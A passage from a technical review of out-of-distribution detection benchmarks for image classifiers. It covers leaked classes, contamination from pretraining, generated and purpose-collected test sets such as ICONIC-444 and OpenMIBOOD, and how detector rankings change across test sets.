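If each of a fixed detector's training classes is called OOD in turn, and every class has the same number of test images, the AUROCs average 0.5. This is because, for any two classes, the AUROC of the first against the second and that of the second against the first add up to 1. So unless every class scores exactly 0.5, some must score below it, and these are the classes near the middle of the data rather than the edge. When Balachandran deliberately did this with five CIFAR-10 classes and a ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis AUROCs ranged from 0.251 for cars to 0.729 for cats.

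The last row of the table suggests a way to find such leaks without retraining, which is to compare ordinary detectors with a linear classifier that is given the OOD labels. If the network has already learned the supposedly OOD class, the linear classifier can usually pick it out almost perfectly, while the detectors, which don't see the labels, do badly because the class is familiar. If the class is new but hard to detect, the linear classifier tends to do less well too. In a test on newsgroup posts, with posts about Mac hardware held out, the detectors scored 0.51 to 0.60 and the linear classifier reached only 0.882.

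Balachandran therefore flags a test set if the linear classifier's AUROC is at least 0.95 but the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors both have AUROCs below 0.65. Tests of this rule used a ResNet-50 and a ViT, each fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. The rule flagged 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and passed 31 of 32 clean settings.

Both misses were CIFAR-10's cat class, one on each network. We would expect this from the averaging argument, since a leaked class near the edge of the data can still look fairly unusual. The only false alarm was CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 on the ResNet-50, where the two values were 0.953 and 0.635.

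The specificity is less impressive than it sounds, because only four of the 32 clean settings were hard pairs of datasets, and the false alarm was one of those four. Another 20 were the leaked settings with the leaked class removed from the fitting data. These were easier than a test with a truly new class, because the network had still learned the removed one. They still make a convincing comparison, since the better detector scored 0.25 to 0.78 with the class in the fitting data and 0.81 to 1.00 without it. Comparing scores with and without the class is more reliable than applying fixed cut-offs. When the rule uses the network's ordinary features, as Balachandran recommends, it fires in only two of five runs on the memos that inspired it.

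The rule was then applied to 12 standard dataset pairs on two networks each, for 24 tests in total. It flagged only one, the same CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 case. This suggests that the rule rarely raises false alarms, but these tests were unlikely to find a leak, because using a second dataset doesn't put that dataset's images into the fitting data.

Passing the rule also doesn't mean that the test images are OOD. The pair CIFAR-10 vs STL-10 passed on both networks, with detector AUROCs of 0.803 and 0.767, even though the two datasets share nine of their ten classes. By the standard that Bitterwolf and colleagues applied to ImageNet, most of STL-10 is contamination. The linear classifier separated the datasets perfectly, presumably by how the images look, because they mostly show the same kinds of things.

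### Held-out classes that overlap the rest

Detectors can fall below chance even when the OOD class is properly held out. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, held out each class of three datasets in turn and fitted simple detectors to the others without using their labels. To predict when this would go wrong, they measured how thoroughly the classes are mixed. For each image $i$, they find the $k$ nearest neighbours and count how many have a different label. Call that number $d_i$. The index is the average share of such neighbours over all $m$ images:

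$$L_k = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_m}{m\,k}$$

The index is 0 if every image's neighbours all belong to its own class, and about 0.9 if ten equally common classes are mixed at random. The table gives the index and the share of held-out classes with an AUROC below 0.5, averaged over three detectors. Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet, and the VAE features are the short codes produced by a variational autoencoder.

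| Dataset | Features | Leakage index | Classes below chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Pixels | 0.243 | 3% |
| FashionMNIST | VAE | 0.235 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.761 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 0.789 | 50% |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.782 | 43% |
| Imagenette | VAE | 0.836 | 50% |

On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a high score from these detectors indicates an unusual image for some held-out classes and a normal image for about as many others. Reversing the scores wouldn't help, because nobody knows in advance which kind of class will appear. Ascárate and colleagues conclude that such a test is weak evidence of a general ability to detect anomalies.

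The index explains only part of the pattern. For FashionMNIST, it is almost the same for pixels and VAE features, yet the share of classes below chance rises from 3% with pixels to 23% with VAE features. The results also come from pixels and from a model trained without labels. A classifier learns to separate its classes, so these results are weak evidence about Ahmed and Courville's held-out-class tests.

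Balachandran tested the index on the 52 leaked and clean settings, labelling each image as ID or OOD. The index distinguished leaked from clean settings with an AUROC of 0.52, compared with 0.995 for a score based on the two-part rule. The comparison was bound to favour the rule, since the settings contained the error the rule was designed to find. A leaked class usually forms its own cluster in a classifier's features, so each image's neighbours have the same label and the index stays low. A benchmark builder concerned about both problems therefore needs to run both checks.

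### Classes seen in pretraining

Large pretrained networks may have already learned about the OOD classes in pretraining, as CLIP probably has. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, warn that this may inflate scores on ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from ImageNet-21K, a common pretraining dataset.

The evidence is mixed on how much pretraining on images similar to the OOD test data inflates detection scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared how well 54 models distinguish ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. Among weaker models, AUROC rose almost in line with classification accuracy. Above roughly 75% accuracy, AUROC varied much more, and it jumped for models whose pretraining data included similar images, although their accuracy hardly changed. That is consistent with inflation, but broad pretraining also teaches a network more features,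 which could help it detect unfamiliar classes too.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations by checking whether pretraining helped more with NINCO classes that have a match in ImageNet-21K. It should have if exposure were the main benefit, but they saw no substantial difference. However, most NINCO classes have a match, so there were few unmatched classes for comparison.

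Exposure to classes during pretraining can't fully explain differences in detection performance. Two vision transformers of the same size were pretrained on the same ImageNet-21K classes but trained in different ways. Their Mahalanobis FPR95s on NINCO were 27.5% and 53.9%, compared with 60.0% and 64.0% without pretraining.

Exposure to OOD classes during pretraining can even make them harder to detect. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer on CIFAR-100. For OOD data they used ImageNet-30, which has 30 of the pretraining classes, minus any that overlapped with CIFAR-100. They also used less familiar sets, such as the low-resolution scenes in iSUN. The table gives the AUROC of MSP. "Supervised" pretraining used ImageNet's labels, and the other methods used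 only the images.

| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | iSUN | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 73.8% | 0.738 | 0.800 |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 76.5% | 0.741 | 0.725 |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 76.3% | 0.742 | 0.717 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v2 | 71.9% | 0.680 | 0.492 |
| ViT-S | Supervised | 75.7% | 0.752 | 0.895 |
| ViT-S | iBOT | 78.5% | 0.788 | 0.555 |
| ViT-S | DINO | 76.5% | 0.782 | 0.566 |

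The supervised networks detected the familiar classes more easily than iSUN, while all the others detected them less easily. The iBOT network was the most accurate classifier in the table, yet it was close to chance at detecting ImageNet-30. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how the networks arrange their features. Training with labels packs each ImageNet class into a tight cluster, which tends to fall outside the regions that the new layer assigns to CIFAR-100's classes. Training without labels leaves the images more scattered, and some fall inside those regions. A benchmark that overlaps with the pretraining data can therefore overstate how well one network detects out-of-distribution images and understate how well another does.

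Even this experiment doesn't measure exposure alone, because ImageNet-30 and iSUN differ in much more than familiarity. The direct test is to remove the OOD classes from the pretraining data and retrain the model. *OpenPatch* (2023) reports such a test for three-dimensional scans of objects. Removing every class that matched or resembled a test class lowered the scores slightly, and the paper attributes most of the drop to having less training data. Removing the same number of unrelated objects instead would test that explanation.

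## How could better test sets be built?

Many of these faults come from reusing datasets collected for another purpose, so several groups have made OOD images specifically for testing. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that nobody had clearly defined what makes a good OOD dataset. They separate how an image looks from what it shows. "Shifted" images look different from the training data but show the same classes. Near-OOD images look similar but show different classes, and far-OOD images differ in both respects.

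### Generating OOD images from the training set

Mukhoti and colleagues generate shifted and near-OOD images using only the training set and generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN has a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real training images. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones, so by default it imitates the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues add two terms to the generator's loss, the quantity that training minimises, to push its images away from the training data in one respect but not the other.

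The term for appearance is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). It compares the features of two images at several layers $l$ of a pretrained network:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x_1, x_2) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\left\lVert f^l(x_1) - f^l(x_2)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $f^l(x)$ stands for the features at layer $l$, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are their height and width. Despite the name, a low value means the images look alike.

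The term for meaning is the mutual information (MI) of an ensemble of $T$ classifiers trained on the ID data. It is the entropy $\mathbb{H}$ of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions $p_t$:

$$\text{MI}(x) = \mathbb{H}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{H}[p_t]$$

Suppose one classifier assigns 100% probability to "dog" for an image and another assigns 100% to "cat". Their average prediction is 50% for each class, which has an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Each classifier's own entropy is 0, so the MI is 0.69. If both assign 100% to "dog", the MI is 0. It is also 0 if both assign 50% to each class, because MI measures how much the classifiers disagree, not how uncertain each one is.

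For near-OOD images, the generator minimises

$$L_{\text{near}} = L_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda_p\,\text{LPIPS} - \lambda_s\,\text{MI}$$

where $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_s$ set the weight of each term. This favours images that look like the training data but divide the ensemble. For shifted images, the two signs are reversed, and the generator alters existing training images instead of inventing new ones. Mukhoti and colleagues then keep only the near-OOD images whose MI falls in a fixed range, which is 0.4 to 0.8 for ImageNet. This removes images that resemble ID ones too closely or too little.

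The table gives some of their AUROCs with ImageNet as the ID dataset. "Ensemble" means the entropy of the average prediction of five networks.

| Network | Detector | Textures | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O | Generated near-OOD | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | MSP | 0.958 | 0.933 | 0.907 | 0.826 | 0.641 |
| ViT-L/16 | Max-Logit | 0.978 | 0.968 | 0.942 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| ViT-L/16 | Ensemble | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.958 | 0.886 | 0.773 |
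| ResNet-50 | MSP | 0.614 | 0.582 | 0.528 | 0.534 | 0.513 |
| ResNet-50 | Ensemble | 0.683 | 0.674 | 0.625 | 0.601 | 0.598 |

For the vision transformers, the generated images are harder than every real set except Species. For the convolutional networks, ImageNet-O is sometimes slightly harder than the generated images too. The transformer results are safer to rely on, because the ResNet-50 figures are suspiciously low compared with the 0.846 that MSP scored on OpenImage-O in Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky's tests of convolutional networks.

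The shifted images still show training classes, so Mukhoti and colleagues used them to test calibration instead of detection. The average gap between ViT-L/16's confidence and its accuracy was 22.8 percentage points, compared with at most 15.0 on the existing shifted sets. They had expected a large gap because their loss rewards changes that alter a network's features while the ensemble's members still agree, and such changes are likely to cause confident mistakes.

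### Who decides what is unfamiliar?

The near-OOD set contains images that an ensemble of classifiers scores as unfamiliar, and for ImageNet that ensemble consists of three fairly small classifiers. All three can give the same wrong answer. Viceroy butterflies, for example, fooled all 525 of Galil and colleagues' classifiers more often than not. If the three classifiers also agreed on "monarch", the MI would be close to 0 and the filter would discard the picture as too familiar. The method therefore tends to leave out the most dangerous unfamiliar images, those that every classifier confidently gets wrong.

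Most of the images don't show a recognisable object either. Mukhoti and colleagues describe them as patches of the original classes in an odd order. They argue that an OOD image doesn't have to show anything real, as long as it looks like the training data and means something different. But an image made of rearranged dog parts arguably still contains a dog. Bitterwolf and colleagues deleted images from NINCO if an ID object was even partly visible, and that rule might exclude many of these images. The checks on the CIFAR-10 version used other classifiers and a statistical measure of resemblance to the training images, but no human reviewers. Some of the drop from 0.992 to 0.886 could therefore come from ID content.

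Their main evidence that the set is useful is that it ranks detectors in broadly the same order as the conventional sets. For each of the six networks in their ImageNet table, all five test sets give exactly the same order. This agreement is weak evidence of the set's quality, because nearly all the detectors use only the classifier's outputs and so have similar strengths. Species also gives the same order, even though more than half of its images show an ImageNet class, so a mostly mislabelled test set can pass this check.

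The argument is also circular, because it relies on the conventional benchmarks that Mukhoti and colleagues set out to replace. They acknowledge assuming that these benchmarks reflect real-world performance. The method may be most useful where no conventional OOD set exists, for example with a new kind of scientific image.

### Asking a text-to-image model

Text-to-image models can generate recognisable objects, and the prompt serves as a label for each image. *GOOD* (2025), for example, uses diffusion models to generate OOD images for training detectors. For a test set, researchers also have to check that each image matches its prompt and that detectors aren't flagging it merely because it is synthetic.

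Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure how far each image has moved from ImageNet instead of drawing a strict line between ID and OOD. They compare drawing that line to the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains you can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. To measure the shift, they split CLIP's features into one half for content and one half for style, then find the distance to nearby ImageNet images in each half. They divide each kind of shift into eight levels, which gives a grid of 64 subsets.

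Real photographs don't fill that grid. Of 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K, only 898 combined the largest content shift with the smallest style shift, and none combined the smallest content shift with the largest style shift. Long and colleagues therefore used a diffusion model to generate 5,000 images per subset, from prompts that paired ImageNet-21K class names with 51 styles, such as "watercolor" and "film noir".

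Each extra level of content shift raised MSP's AUROC by about 5.6 percentage points on the real images but only 2.3 on the generated ones, because most detectors already did better on generated images at the lowest levels. Long and colleagues suspect that the detectors were partly responding to patterns peculiar to generated images. This is plausible, since *GenSyn10* (2026) reports that generated images still differ from real ones in subtle but systematic ways. Compression and image size can add to the problem. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) found that both differ between the real and generated images in common datasets, and recommends matching them.

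Nobody checked the labels of these images by hand. Long and colleagues see this as an advantage because manual checking is slow and subjective, and they treat CLIP as a fair "referee". But CLIP also makes mistakes, and it is not well suited to evaluating detectors that are built on it, such as InterNeg.

*ImageNet-D* (2024) instead relied on people to check its labels. It tests classification rather than OOD detection, using diffusion-generated pictures of familiar objects in varied backgrounds, textures and materials. Graduate students checked the labels first, followed by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, whose tasks included control questions to catch careless answers. To make the test hard, *ImageNet-D* kept images that several models all got wrong. Using more models for this selection lowered other models' accuracy further, though the effect slowed after four. Selecting images this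 way makes a test hard for models in general, whereas ImageNet-O is hardest for the one network used to select it.

*Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2024) has the neatest way to check whether a detector is only reacting to generated pixels. The detectors it tests have to mark which parts of a street scene show an unknown object. To make the test images, a segmentation program finds the road, a diffusion model paints in an object such as a sheep, and the segmentation program then outlines the sheep or rejects the image if it can't find one. The rest of the scene stays almost unchanged. The researchers also paint in familiar objects, such as cars and people, the same way. A detector that only reacts to generated pixels will flag those too and score lower.

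Automatic filtering can also increase the share of wrong labels. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses web and generated images to test which of 560 concepts 37 vision-language models recognise. It counts a concept as OOD for a model if the similarity between the image and the concept's name is below a threshold set for that model. People removed unusable files but did not correct the labels. CLIP then selected a harder subset of 14,285 images that had low similarity to their own labels. Images that don't show the labelled concept would also have low similarity. Every model recognised fewer concepts in the harder subset, and none reached 60%, but wrong labels could partly explain these results.

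### Photographing 3.1 million objects

Collecting new images under controlled conditions avoids many of these doubts. Krumpl and colleagues built ICONIC-444 with a prototype of an industrial sorting machine. Objects slide down a chute and fall past a camera, which photographs them against a plain blue background. The dataset has over 3.1 million images in 444 classes, including 387 classes of food and 57 of other things, such as glass and stones.

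Each image's label comes from the known identity of the object, not from someone judging the picture. The team bought pure materials, ran one class at a time and cleaned the machine after each run. Each image shows a different physical object. Classifiers then flagged suspicious images for people to inspect. The pictures are also new, so older pretrained networks can't have been trained on them, although many will have been trained on other pictures of almonds.

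Krumpl and colleagues define four ID tasks, ranging from seven almond products to 324 foods. Each task has four levels of OOD data. Near-OOD images show other foods, and far-OOD images show non-food objects. "Extreme" images come from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures. Synthetic images imitate faults such as a broken camera or corrupted data.

They tested 22 detectors. The table gives the percentage of OOD images accepted, averaged over the four tasks and two networks. Each cell lists FPR95 and then FPR99, for which the threshold accepts 99% of ID images.

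| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram matrices | 35.7 / 54.6 | 19.8 / 36.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 2.4 |
| ViM | 45.4 / 66.8 | 32.4 / 56.6 | 15.9 / 31.4 | 14.1 / 23.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 48.2 / 68.3 | 36.9 / 58.3 | 20.4 / 35.5 | 23.7 / 32.5 |
| Energy | 59.8 / 78.7 | 48.6 / 69.8 | 55.5 / 66.7 | 53.8 / 68.9 |
| MSP | 68.8 / 87.8 | 60.7 / 82.5 | 57.2 / 75.8 | 62.4 / 79.7 |

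Krumpl and colleagues argue for FPR99 because a factory usually can't afford to discard 5% of its good food. FPR99 needs many ID images, because with only 1,000, just ten fall below the threshold and a few unusual images can shift it. The task with the most ID test images has about 104,000, which puts just over 1,000 below the threshold.

The levels describe what the images show, and they don't always match how hard the images are to detect. At the 95% threshold, the energy score accepts more of the extreme images than of the non-food objects, even though the extreme images look nothing like falling food. The Gram-matrix detector performs best at every level, but on the almond task it accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts.

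Even with this approach, the boundary between ID and OOD is partly a choice. In the 324-food task, the near-OOD images are mostly of damaged items, such as pasta with drilled holes, along with nutshells and substandard products. Someone sorting food wants to reject these, but someone who only wants to name the food would call broken pasta pasta. The main limitation is that a machine like this can only photograph small objects that are available in bulk. The plain background also means that the set can't be used to test how well a detector handles clutter.

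### Medical images and plankton

A test set built for one field can include the unfamiliar inputs that its users will probably meet. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) assembled 14 medical datasets into three benchmarks, for microscope images of tumour tissue, surgical videos and brain scans. They want detectors to flag a change of scanner as well as a new disease, whereas in OpenOOD's full-spectrum setting detectors should accept changes in appearance. Medical training data are often scarce, so a classifier may well fail on images from a new machine.

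Gutbrod and colleagues also had to adapt the usual categories. They count the CT scans as near-OOD, although strictly only the appearance has changed, since a CT scan and an MRI scan of one patient show the same disease. Their reason is that brain shrinkage is harder to see on CT, and a classifier trained on MRI scans can't be expected to work on CT scans.

The best of Gutbrod and colleagues' 24 detectors combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network. Its average AUROC on the near-OOD sets was 0.961, compared with 0.807 for ViM and 0.532 for MSP. It had an advantage because it learned to weight the layers using validation images that included OOD ones. It separated one group of tissue images almost perfectly when the species, cell type, scanner and hospital all differed from the training data, but did much worse when only the cell type was new. The researchers conclude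 that much of its success comes from detecting changes in appearance. The detector is therefore useful for spotting a new scanner, but a hospital shouldn't rely on it to detect a new disease.

Catch-all classes cause another problem. The surgical classifier has a class called "No-Instrument", and it assigned many pictures of bowel polyps to this class with more confidence than it had on its own ID images. The benchmark labels the polyps as far-OOD, but "no instrument" presumably describes most of them correctly.

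The same approach can test generative models. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) leaves some classes out of training, for example all images showing disease, and uses them as near-OOD data for a diffusion model. It uses other kinds of medical images as far-OOD data.

In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) divided a single collection from Daya Bay in China into 54 ID classes, 26 other kinds of plankton as near-OOD, and 12 classes of bubbles, particles and other clutter as far-OOD. Using one collection means a detector can't succeed just by noticing a different dataset. For comparison, they added seven general datasets, including CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST. The table shows FPR95.

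| Detector | Other plankton | Bubbles and particles | General datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 23.1% | 13.8% | 0.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 44.6% | 21.4% | 0.0% |
| Residual | 56.9% | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Energy | 23.6% | 57.4% | 36.5% |
| MSP | 35.3% | 37.3% | 47.4% |

Residual is the part of ViM that ignores the logits. On the general datasets, the first three detectors all look perfect, but Residual accepts more than twice as much unfamiliar plankton as ViM. All these figures somewhat overstate performance, because Han and colleagues report each detector's results on whichever of up to nine networks it performed best with.

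### Criteria for a test set

Seven criteria recur in these proposals, and some conflict. Matching the test images to the training data in appearance makes a result easier to interpret, but real unfamiliar images often look different as well. Choosing hard images usually means using a model to find them, so the test set is no longer independent of models.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* that some benchmarks are trivial, while others are too hard because they contain OOD images that are practically undetectable. They propose a "separability probe" to check whether a benchmark is reasonable.

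| Criterion | Who proposed or applied it | How to check it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ID content | Bitterwolf and colleagues; Recalcati and colleagues, who judge by what an image shows rather than which dataset it came from | Have people inspect every image, or control the objects during collection | Many hours of work, and the loss of doubtful cases |
| Controlled appearance | Ahmed and Courville; de Jorge and colleagues | Try a detector that can't recognise objects, which should do no better than chance; add ID images made in the same way | Fewer possible sources, and no test of changes in appearance |
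| Stated type of shift | Mukhoti and colleagues; Long and colleagues | Measure changes in appearance and meaning separately | Dependence on the network that does the measuring |
| Range of difficulty | Galil and colleagues; Krumpl and colleagues | Report each level separately, and test whether scores really fall as the levels get harder | More images, and more results to report |
| Independence from the detector | Galil and colleagues, in their criticism of ImageNet-O | Fix the images before testing; leave out any network that helped to select them | Less control over difficulty |
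| Relevance to use | Ahmed and Courville; Gutbrod and colleagues; Han and colleagues | Collect images with the equipment that users have, and ask them what goes wrong | Expert labels, and results that may not apply elsewhere |
| Absence from pretraining data | Krumpl and colleagues | Search the pretraining data, or retrain without the OOD classes | Expensive retraining, or new images that later models may train on once they are public |

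## Does the choice of test set change which method looks best?

A flawed test set would do less harm if it lowered every detector's score by the same amount, because the best detector would still come first. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, tested whether detectors rank in the same order across dataset pairs. They ran MSP, ODIN, the Mahalanobis score and their own method, pairwise OOD detection (POD), on 16 pairs with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN as the ID dataset. For each class, POD averages the squared distances from a test image's features to those of 20 training images, then takes the smallest of these averages. Every network was a ResNet-34 trained the same way, and no detector saw OOD images in advance.

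No detector beat another on all 16 pairs. The table shows how often the first detector in each row had the higher AUROC, with the full training set and with a tenth of it.

| Comparison | Full training set | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats POD | 12 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
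| POD beats ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

Some of these wins are tiny: five of the 12 pairs on which Mahalanobis beats ODIN have SVHN as the ID dataset, and its lead on those is at most 0.008. Others are large enough to matter. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and full training data, Mahalanobis leads ODIN by 0.069 when the OOD dataset is SVHN but trails it by 0.032 when the OOD dataset is CIFAR-10.

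Tajwar and colleagues attribute the collapse of Mahalanobis on small training sets to the covariance matrix. A ResNet-34 has 512 final features, so the matrix has about 131,000 separate entries, and with a tenth of CIFAR-100 these are estimated from only 5,000 images. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 also falls from 79% to 37%. A ranking from a large research dataset may therefore not hold for someone with a few hundred labelled images.

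### Two toy datasets

Tajwar and colleagues built two small datasets of points in a plane to show that these reversals can occur even when methods are implemented well. Each dataset has two ID classes. The confidence score is the MSP of a linear classifier, which separates the classes with a straight line and is more confident about points further from that line. The distance score is a point's distance to the nearest training point. Both methods classify the ID test points perfectly.

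In the first dataset, the ID classes are tight clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the OOD points cluster around (6.5, 6.5). The classifier's decision line passes roughly through (−6, −6). The second class is centred about 5.7 from the line, and the OOD cluster is about 17.7 from it on the same side. The classifier is therefore more confident about the OOD points than about the ID ones, so its AUROC is 0. The distance score has an AUROC of 1 because the OOD points are about 12 from the nearest training cluster.

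In the second dataset, one class is a ring of nine points around (−5, −5), plus six more points near (−0.8, −0.8). The other is a ring of 15 points around (8, 8). The OOD points are near (0, 0), closer to the dividing line than any ID point, so the confidence score has an AUROC of 1. But they are also only about 1.1 from the six points near (−0.8, −0.8). Neighbouring points on the first ring are 1.7 apart, and half of the ID points are kept for testing, so many ID test points are further from the nearest training point than the OOD points are. As a result, the distance score has an AUROC of 0.325.

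In the second example, the stragglers make a nearest-neighbour score fail, but other distance scores don't necessarily fail there. If the detector averages the distances to each class's training points and takes the smaller average, as POD does, its AUROC rises from 0.325 to 1. If it averages over both classes together, the AUROC falls to 0 because the OOD points lie between the classes.

### When a bed counts as a bedroom

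The ranking of methods can also change when researchers relabel which classes are OOD. Recalcati and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the scenes in Places365, with ImageNet as the main source of OOD images. They didn't want to count every ImageNet class as OOD, because a scene classifier that labels a photograph of a bed "bedroom" has given an acceptable answer. They discuss ID, near-OOD and far-OOD classes, but their test sets divide classes only into ID and OOD.

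They made this division in two ways. In the automatic version, they matched the class names to concepts in WordNet, averaged three measures of how close two concepts are in the tree, and counted an ImageNet class as ID if it was close enough to a Places365 class. Depending on the threshold, 56, 90 or 140 of the 1,000 classes became ID. They also labelled the classes by hand, counting an object as ID if it typically belongs to one of the scenes, which made 356 classes ID. The hand-labelled sets also include photographs from SUN397, which has 397 scene categories, with a stricter and a looser rule for which of its classes are ID.

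The table gives the AUROCs. OODL fits a separate one-class classifier to features from one of the network's layers.

| OOD test set | MSP | Max-Logit | ODIN | OODL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.948 | 0.990 | 0.978 | 0.998 |
| ImageNet without 32 shared classes | 0.644 | 0.698 | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| WordNet, 56 classes ID | 0.640 | 0.689 | 0.648 | 0.709 |
| WordNet, 140 classes ID | 0.623 | 0.663 | 0.623 | 0.695 |
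| Hand-labelled, stricter rule | 0.696 | 0.759 | 0.724 | 0.675 |
| Hand-labelled, looser rule | 0.698 | 0.764 | 0.727 | 0.684 |

OODL ranks first on the first four sets and last on the two hand-labelled ones. The ranking also depends on the metric. On the ImageNet and WordNet sets, OODL has the highest AUROC, but Max-Logit has a slightly lower FPR95.

The new labels may not fully explain OODL's fall. About 63% of the ID images in the stricter hand-labelled set come from SUN397, so a detector that responds to the source of a photograph would do badly even if the labels were perfect. Recalcati and colleagues also warn that, under some labels, the classifier's mistakes may raise a detector's score. The network tends to classify images of dogs as a vet's office or a kennel, whatever the background. If the benchmark counts such an animal class as ID, a confident wrong answer raises a confidence-based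 detector's score.

MSP was the best detector for finding the network's mistakes on ordinary Places365 images, with an AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.708 for Max-Logit and 0.472 for OODL.

### One detector, 150 test sets

Zhang, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection*, collected 200 public datasets into a suite called Gbench. It includes familiar sets such as LSUN, as well as medical scans, satellite images, and photographs of butterflies and cracks. They ran the ODIN detector on 150 of these with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, and its AUROC ranged from about 0.57 to 1. The same detector can therefore look almost useless or perfect depending on the test set. This spread makes scores from papers with different test sets almost impossible to compare, though it doesn't by itself change which detector scores best.

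The hardest test datasets also depend on the ID dataset. For CIFAR-10, they were faces, drones and monkeys, perhaps because drones look like airplanes, and faces and monkeys look like cats and dogs. When Zhang, Deng and Zheng switched the ID dataset to Clothing1M, a set of clothing photos, the hardest datasets were completely different, and many had white backgrounds, as the clothing photos do. A dataset of leaves was easy for the CIFAR-10 model but very hard for the clothing model, while pictures of cracks and numbers were easy for both.

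### From photographs to tissue and almonds

OpenOOD v1.5 is a larger test of whether rankings carry over from one benchmark to another. Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods and found no method that was best on every benchmark. Among detectors that work on an already trained network, KNN had the highest near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10, at 0.906, but scored 0.711 on ImageNet, below MSP's 0.760. ASH ranked first among these detectors on ImageNet's near sets, at 0.782, but scored 0.753 on CIFAR-10, below MSP's 0.880.

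*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 22 existing detectors and a new one, PRISM, on OpenOOD, the medical benchmarks of Gutbrod and colleagues, and the industrial images in ICONIC-444. PRISM joins features from several layers into one vector and finds the directions in which the training data vary most. It then multiplies the Mahalanobis distance along those directions by the squared length of the part of the vector outside them.

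The table shows average AUROCs. MDS++ is a variant of the Mahalanobis score, and GEN uses the classifier's probabilities.

| Detector | Natural | Medical | Industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.904 | 0.949 | 0.966 |
| Gram matrices | 0.875 | 0.751 | 0.976 |
| MDS++ | 0.872 | 0.841 | 0.961 |
| GEN | 0.858 | 0.579 | 0.743 |
| MSP | 0.815 | 0.578 | 0.731 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.808 | 0.835 | 0.953 |
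| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.748 | 0.984 | 0.938 |

A different method scores best in each column. Rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For the 22 existing detectors, the rank correlation calculated from these published averages is 0.77 between medical and industrial images, 0.64 between natural and industrial, and only 0.19 between natural and medical. Someone choosing a detector for medical images would therefore learn very little from its rank on natural images.

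Differences between broad families of detectors carry over to new test sets better than exact rankings do. Feature-based detectors, which measure how unusual an image's features are, mostly still work on medical images, while detectors that rely on the classifier's confidence often don't. MSP, a confidence-based detector, scored 0.400 on the surgical videos, which is below chance. *SABRE* (2026), which introduces a system for selecting detectors, found the same split on tissue images. Confidence-based detectors that did well on natural images fell below chance, while the feature-based Mahalanobis score remained reliable.

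But a new set of natural images can also change the ranking of methods. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark drawn from ImageNet's own validation images, a detector from the Mahalanobis family was the best or within 2.3 points of the best on every network. Detectors that modify activations or weights, a group that includes ASH, were the weakest. No combination of network and detector had an FPR95 below 64.4%.

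Studies can rank methods differently even when they use the same test images. Zhang and colleagues and Krumpl and colleagues both tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's two near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, but with different trained weights. ReAct beat Mahalanobis by 0.774 to 0.554 in the first study and lost by 0.651 to 0.765 in the second. This reversal must come from the networks or from how the researchers ran the detectors.

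A detector's implementation can change its score a lot. The Gram-matrix detector averages 0.587 on CIFAR-10's near sets in OpenOOD v1.5, but Krumpl and colleagues report 0.837, even though they used OpenOOD's released networks.

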